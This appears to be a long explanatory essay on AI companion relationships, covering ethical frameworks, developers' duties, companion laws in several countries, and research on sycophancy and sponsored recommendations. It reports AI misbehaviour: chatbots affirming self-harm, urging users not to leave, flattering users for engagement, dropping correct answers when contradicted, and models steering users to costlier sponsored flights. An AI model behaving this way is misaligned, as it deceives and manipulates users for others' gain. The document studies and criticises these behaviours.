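Flourishing means growing into the kind of person one wants to be, including someone who can live well with others. Manzini and colleagues accept that benefit and flourishing may both come down to well-being, but they use "benefit" to emphasise particular, short-term effects and "flourishing" to emphasise the course of a whole life. Shannon Vallor, one of the paper's authors, gave Hendrix the example of a companion that relieves someone's loneliness while cutting them off from everyone else. If the company then switched it off, that person might no longer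 know how to make friends.

Autonomy means acting on one's own motives. Doctors respect a patient's autonomy by asking for consent, which is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, is free from other people's control and knows the relevant facts. Accepting an AI assistant's terms and conditions on the first day is a poor substitute for this kind of consent, because many users don't read them, and someone who signs up for help with recipes can't foresee confiding in the assistant two years later.

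Care is a commitment to meet another person's needs. Carers have power over the people they look after, so they have to be attentive and get to know each one. Manzini and colleagues apply this value mainly to developers.

They do not rank the four values, and they say each may matter more or less depending on the context. This makes it somewhat unclear how to use them. If the values are minimal requirements, failing one should be enough to make a relationship inappropriate. If their importance varies, success on the others might outweigh a failure on one.

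### Four ways a relationship can go wrong

An assistant can harm its user directly. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted people, and a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner recommended recipes for chlorine gas and for sandwiches containing glue and ant poison. Users often provoked such replies with strange requests. More troubling, a study of Replika users found that the companion sometimes said yes when people asked whether they should harm themselves. Manzini and colleagues want developers to test for such replies before release and, with users' consent, to study the effects afterwards.

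An assistant can also be such easy company that it stunts personal growth. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who complained that people come with baggage and ego, whereas with the companion "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Someone who never hears disagreement has less reason to wonder whether they are wrong. Vallor compares this to a genetic condition that prevents people from feeling physical pain, so they often injure themselves badly.

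Developers could add a setting for how much an assistant disagrees, but Vallor doubts that this would preserve the value of friction. A user would probably choose enough disagreement to make conversation interesting and avoid the kind that hurts. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, propose that assistants should distance themselves, disengage or discourage the user when the user behaves badly. An assistant that ended a conversation because its user was abusive would at least provide friction that the user had not chosen, though the company would still decide what counts as bad behaviour.

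Emotional dependence becomes a problem when someone can exploit it. Attachment to an assistant may be as harmless as a child's fondness for a toy, but if a user can hardly give the assistant up, whoever controls it has power over that user. People also exploit each other's affection, but a manipulative husband risks losing his wife's respect, while an assistant has no feelings for a user's anger to hurt. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of the chatbots young adults use for romance, found that features of the chatbots' replies work together to manufacture intimacy.

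Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never create emotional dependence on purpose, for instance by having an assistant claim that it missed the user. Dependence can also arise by accident, so they want developers to test for it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers and companion chatbots, adds that a companion should let conversations end naturally and never express jealousy or distress when a user leaves.

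A user is materially dependent on an assistant when leaving or losing it would cause them practical difficulties. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't join a programme that would help them get around the city, because their assistant already does so. If the developer withdraws the assistant and does nothing to help, that person can no longer get around and may have missed the chance to join the programme. Such dependence is a problem when the developer has no matching duty to the user.

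### A widower's evenings

Suppose a retired bus driver whose wife died last spring talks to a general-purpose assistant for an hour every evening. He began by asking how to cook her stew.

The conversations seem to benefit him. He feels less lonely afterwards, which the short-term experiments make plausible, and he sleeps better. But one night he asks whether he can take a sleeping tablet after two whiskies. The harm from a wrong answer could outweigh months of comfort, especially as he has come to trust the assistant.

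Whether he is flourishing depends on the rest of his week. He may still have lunch with his daughter on Sundays, or he may have dropped his bowls club because the assistant is easier company. One evening's conversation could look the same in both cases, so a developer that checked only individual replies would miss the difference.

A widower's autonomy depends partly on what his assistant does when he stays away. If it says the next day that it was worried about him, he may start coming back to spare its feelings. Manzini and colleagues name recently bereaved people as needing particular protection. If the company offers, for an extra fee, to make the assistant talk like his wife, he might sincerely want this. But a decision made in the first months of grief is a weak basis for an arrangement that could last for years. The company could wait, or ask him again later.

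Care matters because the assistant a man talks to may also remind him to take his heart pills and order his shopping. If the company closed the service with a week's notice, he would lose this help as well as the conversation.

None of this makes his evenings inappropriate in themselves. The case becomes difficult if he knows what he is talking to, could stop whenever he liked and feels better for it, but no longer wants to see anyone else. Benefit and autonomy are reasons to leave him alone, while flourishing is a reason against the arrangement. Manzini and colleagues do not rank these values, so they give no verdict on such a case.

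### Is it paternalistic to protect him?

Adults may marry unwisely or watch television alone every night, and few people think a company or government should stop them. The widower could reasonably ask why his relationship with his assistant should be treated differently.

Manzini and colleagues have a partial answer. Most of their recommendations restrict developers, not users, and they don't claim that everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement. The widower can still talk to his assistant all evening even if it can't pretend to worry about him. He might miss hearing that it worries, but he loses only a false statement that pressured him to return.

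Another reply, from *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), is that people's preferences change within a relationship. If a year of effortless conversation has made the widower lose his taste for other people, his stated preference for the assistant is weaker evidence that it is good for him. But marriages and hobbies change people's preferences too, and Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that supportive relationships can even strengthen autonomy by building confidence, though it describes AI companions as a more ambiguous case.

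The objection is stronger against attempts to decide what a user really wants. Manzini and colleagues distinguish the preferences people reveal through clicks and ratings from those they would hold if they were well informed and had time to think. The second kind is a better guide to what is good for someone, but nobody can observe it, so an employee or a model would have to guess. A notice that tells an adult how long he has been talking lets him decide whether to stop, while a company that cut him off after an hour would be deciding for him. Manzini and colleagues suggest firm time limits mainly as something parents could set for children. Judging a relationship inappropriate doesn't by itself entitle anyone to end it.

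### Whose values, and who else pays?

Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on Western traditions and may not represent how other cultures judge relationships. Vallor told Hendrix that the idea of guiding one's own life is central to moral thinking, particularly in the West. Manzini and colleagues respond that each value can take a different form in different places. In large international medical studies, for example, researchers have adapted consent to local ideas of autonomy and have sometimes sought the consent of a whole community as well.

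This answers only part of the objection, because it shows how to apply the four values differently but not whether they are the right four. In a tradition that puts family obligations first, people might begin by asking how the widower's evenings affect his daughter, who does not appear in any of the four risks.

She may also have a complaint, because if her father stops coming to lunch, she loses his company and perhaps his help with her children, however content he is. Manzini and colleagues recognise that a relationship can be inappropriate because it harms others, but they largely set this aside to focus on the user. In the interview, Vallor extended the worry to communities. She imagined an assistant that made people so capable on their own that they no longer felt a need to help others.

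The best reply is that flourishing includes living well with other people, so a relationship that turned the widower into a recluse would probably fail the test. But someone can flourish at other people's expense, and relatives don't have an unlimited claim on a person's time. If he had missed the same lunches because he had taken up marathon running, his daughter might be hurt without being wronged. Her claim would be much stronger if she were ten years old and he were talking to the assistant instead of looking after her. To settle such cases, the account would need a separate test of what the user owes other people.

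### A machine that cannot care back

People usually value relationships in which both sides can benefit, grow, make choices and care for each other. Assuming an assistant experiences nothing, it can do none of these. It might then be a mistake to judge the assistant by values people developed for one another.

Manzini and colleagues reply that some valuable human relationships, such as that between parent and child, are not fully reciprocal either. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a parent feels something for a baby, while the assistant that appears to care for the widower feels nothing. Their better reply is that many of the risks exist because the assistant differs from a person. It can play on someone's feelings because it has none of its own to protect. The four values then serve as a test of how the person is affected, whether or not the connection counts as a relationship.

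Kirk and colleagues agree that the user's perception is what matters, and call the question of whether the AI system feels it is in a relationship "largely irrelevant". Their view is convincing for psychological effects, since one-sided attachments between people also influence behaviour and well-being. It is less convincing for the worth of the relationship, because the widower might feel better every evening and still mind that nobody is listening.

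A lack of feeling can also be useful. Iason Gabriel told Hendrix that an assistant gives up none of its own time or plans when it helps someone, which changes what the help means. But he added that it could be endlessly patient with a person who has dementia. Family caregivers get tired and can lose patience, for example after answering the same question thirty times in a day.

Benjamin Lange of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich thinks this debate overlooks the company that provides the AI. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), he argues that the provider of an AI companion can rewrite its personality overnight, or replace it while the relationship carries on. A human friend can change, but no outsider can do either of these things to her. Even parents who employ a nanny can set her hours and dismiss her, but can't change her temperament.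 Lange also argues that the user can't hold the company to account within the conversation.

Lange illustrates the point with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a play in which Christian woos Roxane with words that Cyrano feeds him. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, Lange argues, she could not hold Christian to words that were not his, and Cyrano would still be outside the relationship. Telling users that a company runs their companion therefore doesn't solve the problem. He concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to encourage people to expect the commitment of a personal relationship while keeping the power to change it. Other considerations can outweigh this, so Lange's argument does not rule out a companion that helps a lonely man, but it does give the company obligations to him.

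### What the developer owes

Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers could learn from professions that deal with vulnerable people. Therapists are friendly but take steps to keep an emotional distance, and an assistant could do the same. This would suit the widower's general-purpose assistant fairly well, but not an app that sells romance, because emotional distance would defeat its purpose.

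*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by basing the norms on the AI's role, so that a tutor would have different obligations from a therapist or a romantic partner. But a general assistant changes roles without notice. The widower's assistant was a cookery teacher in April and a confidant by June, and someone has to decide when the norms for a confidant begin to apply.

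Kirk and colleagues approach the problem through alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want and value. A system that talks to someone every day helps to shape that person's goals, yet researchers often treat those goals as fixed and train the system to serve them. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for "socioaffective alignment", which means judging a system by how it behaves within the relationship it forms with its user as the user's feelings and preferences change.

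They worry about "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way that nobody intended. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more to clean up. In the social version, an assistant uses flattery or emotional appeals to get longer conversations or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Replika chatbots, for instance, have urged users not to delete the app. Training can produce such behaviour without anyone planning it.

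Kirk and colleagues pose three dilemmas for developers. Should an assistant satisfy what a user wants now or challenge them for their later good? How can people make their own choices when the assistant influences their preferences? How should people balance the assistant's companionship against their need for other people? Kirk and colleagues do not resolve these dilemmas, which largely repeat the ideas of flourishing and autonomy. But they add attention to change over time, and they suggest that systems should detect worrying patterns early and help users notice aspects of a relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. In September, the widower's assistant might tell him that he now talks to it for twice as long as in June and ask whether he is happy with that. He would still decide for himself, though the company would have to monitor some very private conversations to know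 when to ask.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), Lange bases the developer's duties on the law of trustees and similar agents. A fiduciary has undertaken to act in another person's interest and has discretion over things that matter greatly to that person. Fiduciaries owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour. An employer has power over employees but is not their fiduciary, because it has not undertaken to act for them. Lange argues that a developer does make this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for its user and invites reliance, even if the contract disclaims it. All four duties then apply, but they are stricter for a companion than for an office tool.

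A developer can therefore breach its duties without harming anyone. If it trained an assistant to prolong conversations for the company's benefit, it would be disloyal even if a trial found no effect on users' well-being. Because harm has been hard to measure, a duty of loyalty is easier to apply than a test of harm. But it depends on a contested claim, and Lange notes that legal scholars have long disputed a similar proposal for digital services in general. Manzini and colleagues, more cautiously, do not apply the professional rules directly to developers, but think the moral reasons behind those rules carry over once people depend on an assistant for essential needs.

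Both views imply duties when a service changes or ends. Manzini and colleagues say that developers should at least try to limit the harm if they discontinue an assistant. Lange's paper on companions says that a company should not let a companion promise always to be there unless the company is committed to keeping that promise. The company should also give notice before an update that alters a companion's personality and let users opt out for a time. If it closes the service, it should help users move elsewhere and let them take their conversation history with them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that companies should preserve shared history across upgrades and not deliberately weaken old versions to make attached users pay for new ones. Notice matters because, according to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), users experience a sudden break in the relationship when a system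 changes without warning.

A notice period could also keep a harmful product in use. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas, then withdrew it within days. Lange cites the release as an example of a company changing a relationship unilaterally, but the withdrawal was unilateral too, and a month's notice would have left people with the worse version for longer. Any duty to give notice needs an exception for urgent safety problems, though companies will be tempted to use it for other changes.

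The duty is hardest to enforce when a company goes bankrupt, because it may have no staff or money left to help anyone move. It would have to prepare from the start, for instance by making conversation histories easy to export. Lange points out that users who run a companion on their own computer and control how it behaves don't depend on a provider in this way. A company that is closing could release its software so that users can do this. The widower would probably need his daughter to install it, and he would need another way to remember his pills from the first day.

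## What limits have governments and companies set on human-like AI, and do they work?

Since late 2025, governments in the United States, China and Europe have begun to regulate how AI systems present themselves to users. Some rules require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Others restrict how the AI may behave, for example by banning systems that pose as a teenager's girlfriend. Companies have also set their own limits, sometimes before the law required them.

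### Rules about what users are told

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. *Section 1701* (New York State Senate, 2025) prohibits offering a companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service.

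California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and requires fewer notices. Operators must notify an adult only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

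Operators in California must also have a suicide protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how often they referred someone to a crisis service. These reports will not show whether the referrals helped, and a company that is good at detecting distress will report more referrals than one that misses it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments weakened the bill by removing the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors and replacing outside audits with self-reporting, which lost it some support. In September 2026, the governor signed a separate law on chatbots' risks to children that requires independent audits.

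In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026. Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Like California's rule for adults, this protects people who might mistake an AI for a person, but it changes little for someone who opens a companion app knowing it is AI.

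The two American laws also treat general assistants differently. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. California's law covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, and exempts office tools only if they are used for nothing else. An assistant that helps with both spreadsheets and break-ups therefore probably falls under California's law but may fall outside New York's. If so, New York's law may not cover the accidental users whom Shi and colleagues describe.

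### Rules about how the machine behaves

China directly regulates emotional dependence on AI. Five government departments issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI services in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the articles. Providers must not induce dependence that damages a user's real relationships or offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must remind users after every two hours of continuous use and whenever they detect over-reliance. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat histories. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* adds that providers must detect emotional distress and may not train models on sensitive personal data from companion conversations.

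China exempts work assistants from its rules on human-like AI only if they do not offer sustained emotional interaction, so marketing a product as a work assistant is not enough to exempt it. The ban on inducing dependence is harder to apply, because a provider has to guess where the regulator will draw the line between dependence and heavy but satisfied use.

New York has since adopted a stricter law for minors, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) says the law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including those not marketed as companions. With minors, a chatbot may not claim to be alive or to have feelings, suggest that it has a personal relationship with them, flatter them or encourage them to keep secrets. It also may not use anything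 they said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that companies must apply the same limits to anyone they have not confirmed is an adult.

In the Associated Press article *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, says several of these categories are broad or undefined. She asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" might be claiming a feeling or just being polite. This is a real problem, but most of the list concerns statements a developer can identify, such as a claim to be someone's boyfriend.

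The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. It would also require companions to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials, according to Senator Blumenthal's office in *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Civil liberties groups say its language is too broad, The Record reports in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

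| Rule | Who is covered | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Services that simulate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction | The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees compliance | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026 |
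| New York's 2025 law | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| New York's 2026 law | Conversational AI used by minors or people of unconfirmed age | Attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since August 2026 |
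| GUARD Act | AI companions, with a ban for minors | Criminal penalties for sexual content involving minors or for urging them to harm themselves | Passed by a Senate committee; not law |

Only the state can seek penalties under New York's 2025 law. Individuals cannot sue, and the fines will pay for suicide prevention, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, individuals can sue, but they have to show that a violation injured them, which would be hard if the violation was a missing notice. States can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

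### Do reminders help?

Lawmakers have widely adopted reminders that a chatbot isn't human, although there is little evidence that they work. Researchers at Michigan State University and the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee argue that users already know this and that repeated reminders may do harm. Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State warns in WXPR's *Wisconsin and Michigan researchers* that vulnerable people may see a chatbot as their only safe outlet, so repeatedly telling them it isn't real could make them feel worse.

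Schimmelpfennig and colleagues showed that people can still find a chatbot human-like when they know it is a machine, so a reminder may change little. It is plausible that reminders also do harm, but Campos-Castillo and colleagues offer no experiment that shows this, and they call for more research before states adopt broad rules.

People who favour reminders can reply that some users become confused about what an AI companion is. Some of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought they might meet their companion outside the chat. A long conversation can also drift further into the fiction that the chatbot has feelings, but a notice the company writes in advance stays the same.

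Much of the disagreement may come from combining reminders about time spent with reminders that the companion is not a person, as California requires in notices to minors. Telling people they have been chatting for three hours gives them a reason to stop without addressing whether their companion is real, while telling them it is not a person might hurt someone who has nobody else to talk to. Some of the Chinese users whose companions disappeared in July 2026 said they would have accepted time reminders, which suggests that attached users may mind those less.

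The timing of the notices limits their effect. Even the heaviest users in the four-week ChatGPT trial chatted too little each day to trigger a reminder set for two or three hours. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would see only New York's opening notice. Someone who talks for 16 hours without a break would see five reminders, but would probably need more than a message that is easy to dismiss.

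Researchers could settle some of this with a randomized trial. They could assign adults who use AI companions to get a reminder to take a break, a reminder that the companion is not human, both or neither, then measure distress, loneliness and time spent chatting over several months. Companies could run such a trial cheaply, since the law already requires them to build the reminders. They would need to recruit lonely users in particular, because an average over all users could hide the harm that Campos-Castillo predicts.

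### Age limits and changes to the model

Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, while facing lawsuits from families. In China, the companion app Xingye restricts minors but does not fully ban them. Yuan and colleagues cite reports that the app's mode for minors asks for a guardian's details, offers fewer characters and limits access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

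An effective age limit will reduce teenagers' use of a product, but nobody has shown that it makes them better off. Some may talk to friends instead, and others may move to an app with weaker safeguards. Companies also have to know who is a teenager to enforce the limit. Some Chinese users complained that platforms had put their accounts into minor mode without explanation. In New York, adults who decline an age check will get the restricted version, though the law requires companies to offer more than one way of proving age and to delete the data afterwards.

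*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and that lawmakers are copying them for chatbots. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation. The report counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. But Figueroa's figures suggest that many parents don't know their child uses a chatbot, so they wouldn't know to turn on parental controls.

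Limits on the model's behaviour have better experimental support. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that making a chatbot act less as if it wants a relationship would reduce users' attachment to it, with little loss of well-being. But all the participants were adults, so the result may not apply to the minors covered by New York's new rules.

The evidence for New York's 12-hour limit on using personal information is weaker. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, such information mattered less for closeness than repeated conversation did. The limit may still protect privacy. But read literally, it could also stop a chatbot from using a girl's message last week about not eating when she writes tonight that she can't sleep, unless an exception applies.

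Developers can make such changes if they choose to. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80 percent. OpenAI judged the replies by its own standard, and the figure doesn't measure how users fared.

### When a companion disappears

Limits on human-like AI can hurt the users they are supposed to protect if those users are already attached to it. In February 2023 the developer of Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority acted against the company. Users kept their accounts and their companions' names, but many felt that someone else had taken the companion's place. Researchers call this identity discontinuity and documented anger and mourning among users. The following month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

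OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for commercial and technical reasons. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. In February 2026, OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people, though many of them may have preferred the model for their work.

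The Chinese withdrawals in the summer of 2026 were more complete. Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, all general assistants, shut down the characters that users had created, including virtual lovers and imitations of dead relatives. ByteDance let Doubao users view their histories until 15 October, and Alibaba told Qianwen users to save everything before the shutdown. Dedicated companion apps such as ByteDance's Maoxiang stayed open with new restrictions.

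The new rules did not clearly require this. They ban virtual partners for minors but not for adults. Yuan and colleagues stress that the timing does not prove the rules caused any company's decision. Some users blamed the regulator, while others suspected that ByteDance wanted to move them to Maoxiang. Closing a free feature may also have been cheaper than checking every character on it.

To study the reaction, Yuan and colleagues collected posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, between 10 April and 10 August 2026. A language model screened 4,035 posts for relevance, and the researchers sampled 120 of the 1,556 it kept. Of these, 31 were no longer accessible, leaving 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Two people independently coded part of the material and agreed closely.

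Many users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere by copying over chat histories, character descriptions and voice recordings. Those with technical skills helped strangers save their records. Some users felt that the companion had returned. Others found that it invented shared memories, or used the same loving words without the old warmth. One person compared the move to losing a lover for a second time. Running a model at home would give users more control, but when this was suggested to one user, they replied that they didn't own a computer.

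Users protested by filing complaints with the companies and consumer agencies, promoting hashtags, organising boycotts and discussing lawsuits. Some claimed that the companies had disposed of their digital property. Users disagreed over a campaign to leave bad reviews for Maoxiang, because its users also had companions to lose. Some called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors. Few of the proposals that Yuan and colleagues describe rejected regulation altogether. Users asked for stronger protection of minors, choice for adults, longer notice, full exports and read-only access to old conversations.

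These accounts show what the loss was like for people who wrote about it, but not how common that experience was. People who weren't very upset and just deleted the app had little reason to post, and some commenters may never have had a companion. Posts from after the shutdown were more likely to be missing (14 of 34 had disappeared), so the study captures less of how people adapted. It also ended less than a month after most of the closures. Some users may have felt better by the autumn, or turned to other people, as the regulators presumably hoped.

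China's rules give people in this position some protection. Providers must give notice before they end a service and let users copy their chats, which partly matches the duties proposed by Lange and by Manzini and colleagues. But the rules set no minimum notice period, and a copied chat log doesn't restore a companion. Replika's partial reversal suggests a gentler approach for adults, in which a new limit applies at once to new users and existing users get time to leave or adjust. This approach would be harder to justify for a 14-year-old with a virtual girlfriend, who may have more to lose the longer the relationship continues.

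## Whom does an assistant serve when the user, the company and the public want different things?

An advanced AI assistant is supposed to act in line with its user's expectations. But a company builds the assistant and has to earn money from it, and what the assistant does for one person can affect strangers. Gabriel and colleagues therefore think alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who don't use an assistant.

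### How the balance can go wrong

Gabriel and colleagues consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. They list six such imbalances, and two failures that harm someone without benefiting anyone. Their examples of these are all hypothetical.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Favours the assistant over the user | An assistant that earns its reward by finishing tasks talks its user into an easier goal |
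| Favours the assistant over society | An assistant whose goal is to attract readers persuades its user to spread a false rumour |
| Favours the user over society | Vallor's assistant fills a restaurant with invented bookings so that one couple can have a quiet dinner |
| Favours the developer over the user | A travel assistant recommends an overpriced flight because the airline pays its developer a commission |
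| Favours the developer over society | A company releases an assistant that it knows will help fraudsters, because a delay would cost it customers |
| Favours society over the user | A government makes assistants refuse to discuss a lawful protest and cites national security |
| Harms the user and benefits nobody | A fault makes the assistant book a flight for the wrong month |
| Harms society and benefits nobody | An assistant often misunderstands one dialect, so its speakers get worse service |

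Favouring the user over the developer is usually fine. For example, strong privacy protection may deprive a company of data it wants, which could make the product unprofitable but not unethical. Favouring the user over the assistant is also morally fine if the assistant has no moral standing, as Gabriel and colleagues assume.

The word "disproportionately" is hard to apply, because every company that charges for a product gains something at its customers' expense, and the list doesn't specify how large a commission is too large. Gabriel and colleagues think intuition is enough in many cases. For the rest, they want principles that people have agreed on through a fair public process.

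### How payment can lead to flattery

A company that sells advertising earns more when people chat more, because it can show them more ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms with both ads and subscriptions, also assumes that better service makes the ads more valuable. Advertising can therefore give a company a reason to improve its free product as well as to prolong conversations.

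Subscriptions with a fixed fee work differently, because each extra conversation adds to the company's computing costs but not to its revenue. But subscribers have to like the assistant enough to renew, so both business models reward a product that people want to come back to.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which participants rated agreeable replies about 9 percent higher for quality than less agreeable ones. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were more willing to use it again.

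Training can then build this preference into the model. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's replies and adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. If people give higher ratings to replies that take their side, the model learns to side with users. This produces sycophancy even if nobody at the company wants it.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so companies have reason to avoid flattery that is obvious enough to embarrass them. They have less reason to remove flattery that users don't notice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users were unlikely to notice sycophancy.

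The link from business model to flattery is still an inference. Cheng and colleagues showed that people prefer agreement, but they did not compare assistants funded by advertising with those funded by subscriptions. They found sycophancy in models from many developers, so training on approval may be enough to produce it, however the company earns its money.

### What sycophantic assistants do to their users

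Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse a user's actions. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39 percent of the time. The researchers report a rate 47 percent higher for the models, apparently meaning percentage points, which would make it about 86 percent.

They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the posts. A forum vote doesn't prove that someone behaved badly, and the researchers acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

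The researchers ran two experiments to find out how this affects users. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or, like the forum, told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set either to agree readily or not to.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at about 2 points and 1.5 points, and appeared whether the replies sounded human or machine-like. An assistant's flattery can therefore make someone more stubborn even if the assistant doesn't have a warm personality.

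One possible reason is that the agreeable model mentioned the other person, and how things might look to them, less often.

The participants reported their intentions immediately after a single conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. In the imagined quarrels, one group read praise and the other read criticism, so the gap between them combines the effects of both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing an agreeable model with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Its main finding, given in the title, suggests that flattery itself has an effect.

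Sycophancy affects factual answers too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of cases involving medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7 percent of cases, the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after the user disagreed. The paper also cites research in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

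*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious response, warning people, with 2,610 participants who discussed real conflicts with an AI system. A label that said only that the chatbot was AI, much like the notices several laws now require, had no detectable effect. A label that said the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong made people trust it less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make up.

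People can apparently distrust a flattering assistant and still believe its flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that labels may therefore give a false sense of protection. If so, developers would have to change the model itself, and users may like the changed model less.

### Assistants with a sponsor

Advertising adds another party, whose interests the user may not know about. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle this conflict as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions asked the model to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission, but left the decision to the model. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

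Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of users who seemed poor.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted an equation to the models' choices:

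P = σ(α + β(c₁ − c₂)/w + γrc₂)

P is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight. The cheap flight costs c₁ and the sponsored one c₂, the user's wealth is w, and the commission rate is r. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's starting inclination towards the sponsored flight is α, its sensitivity to the user's extra cost is β, and its sensitivity to the company's commission is γ. Dividing by wealth matters because an extra $300 is 0.3 percent of the wealth of someone with $100,000 but 30 percent for someone with $1,000.

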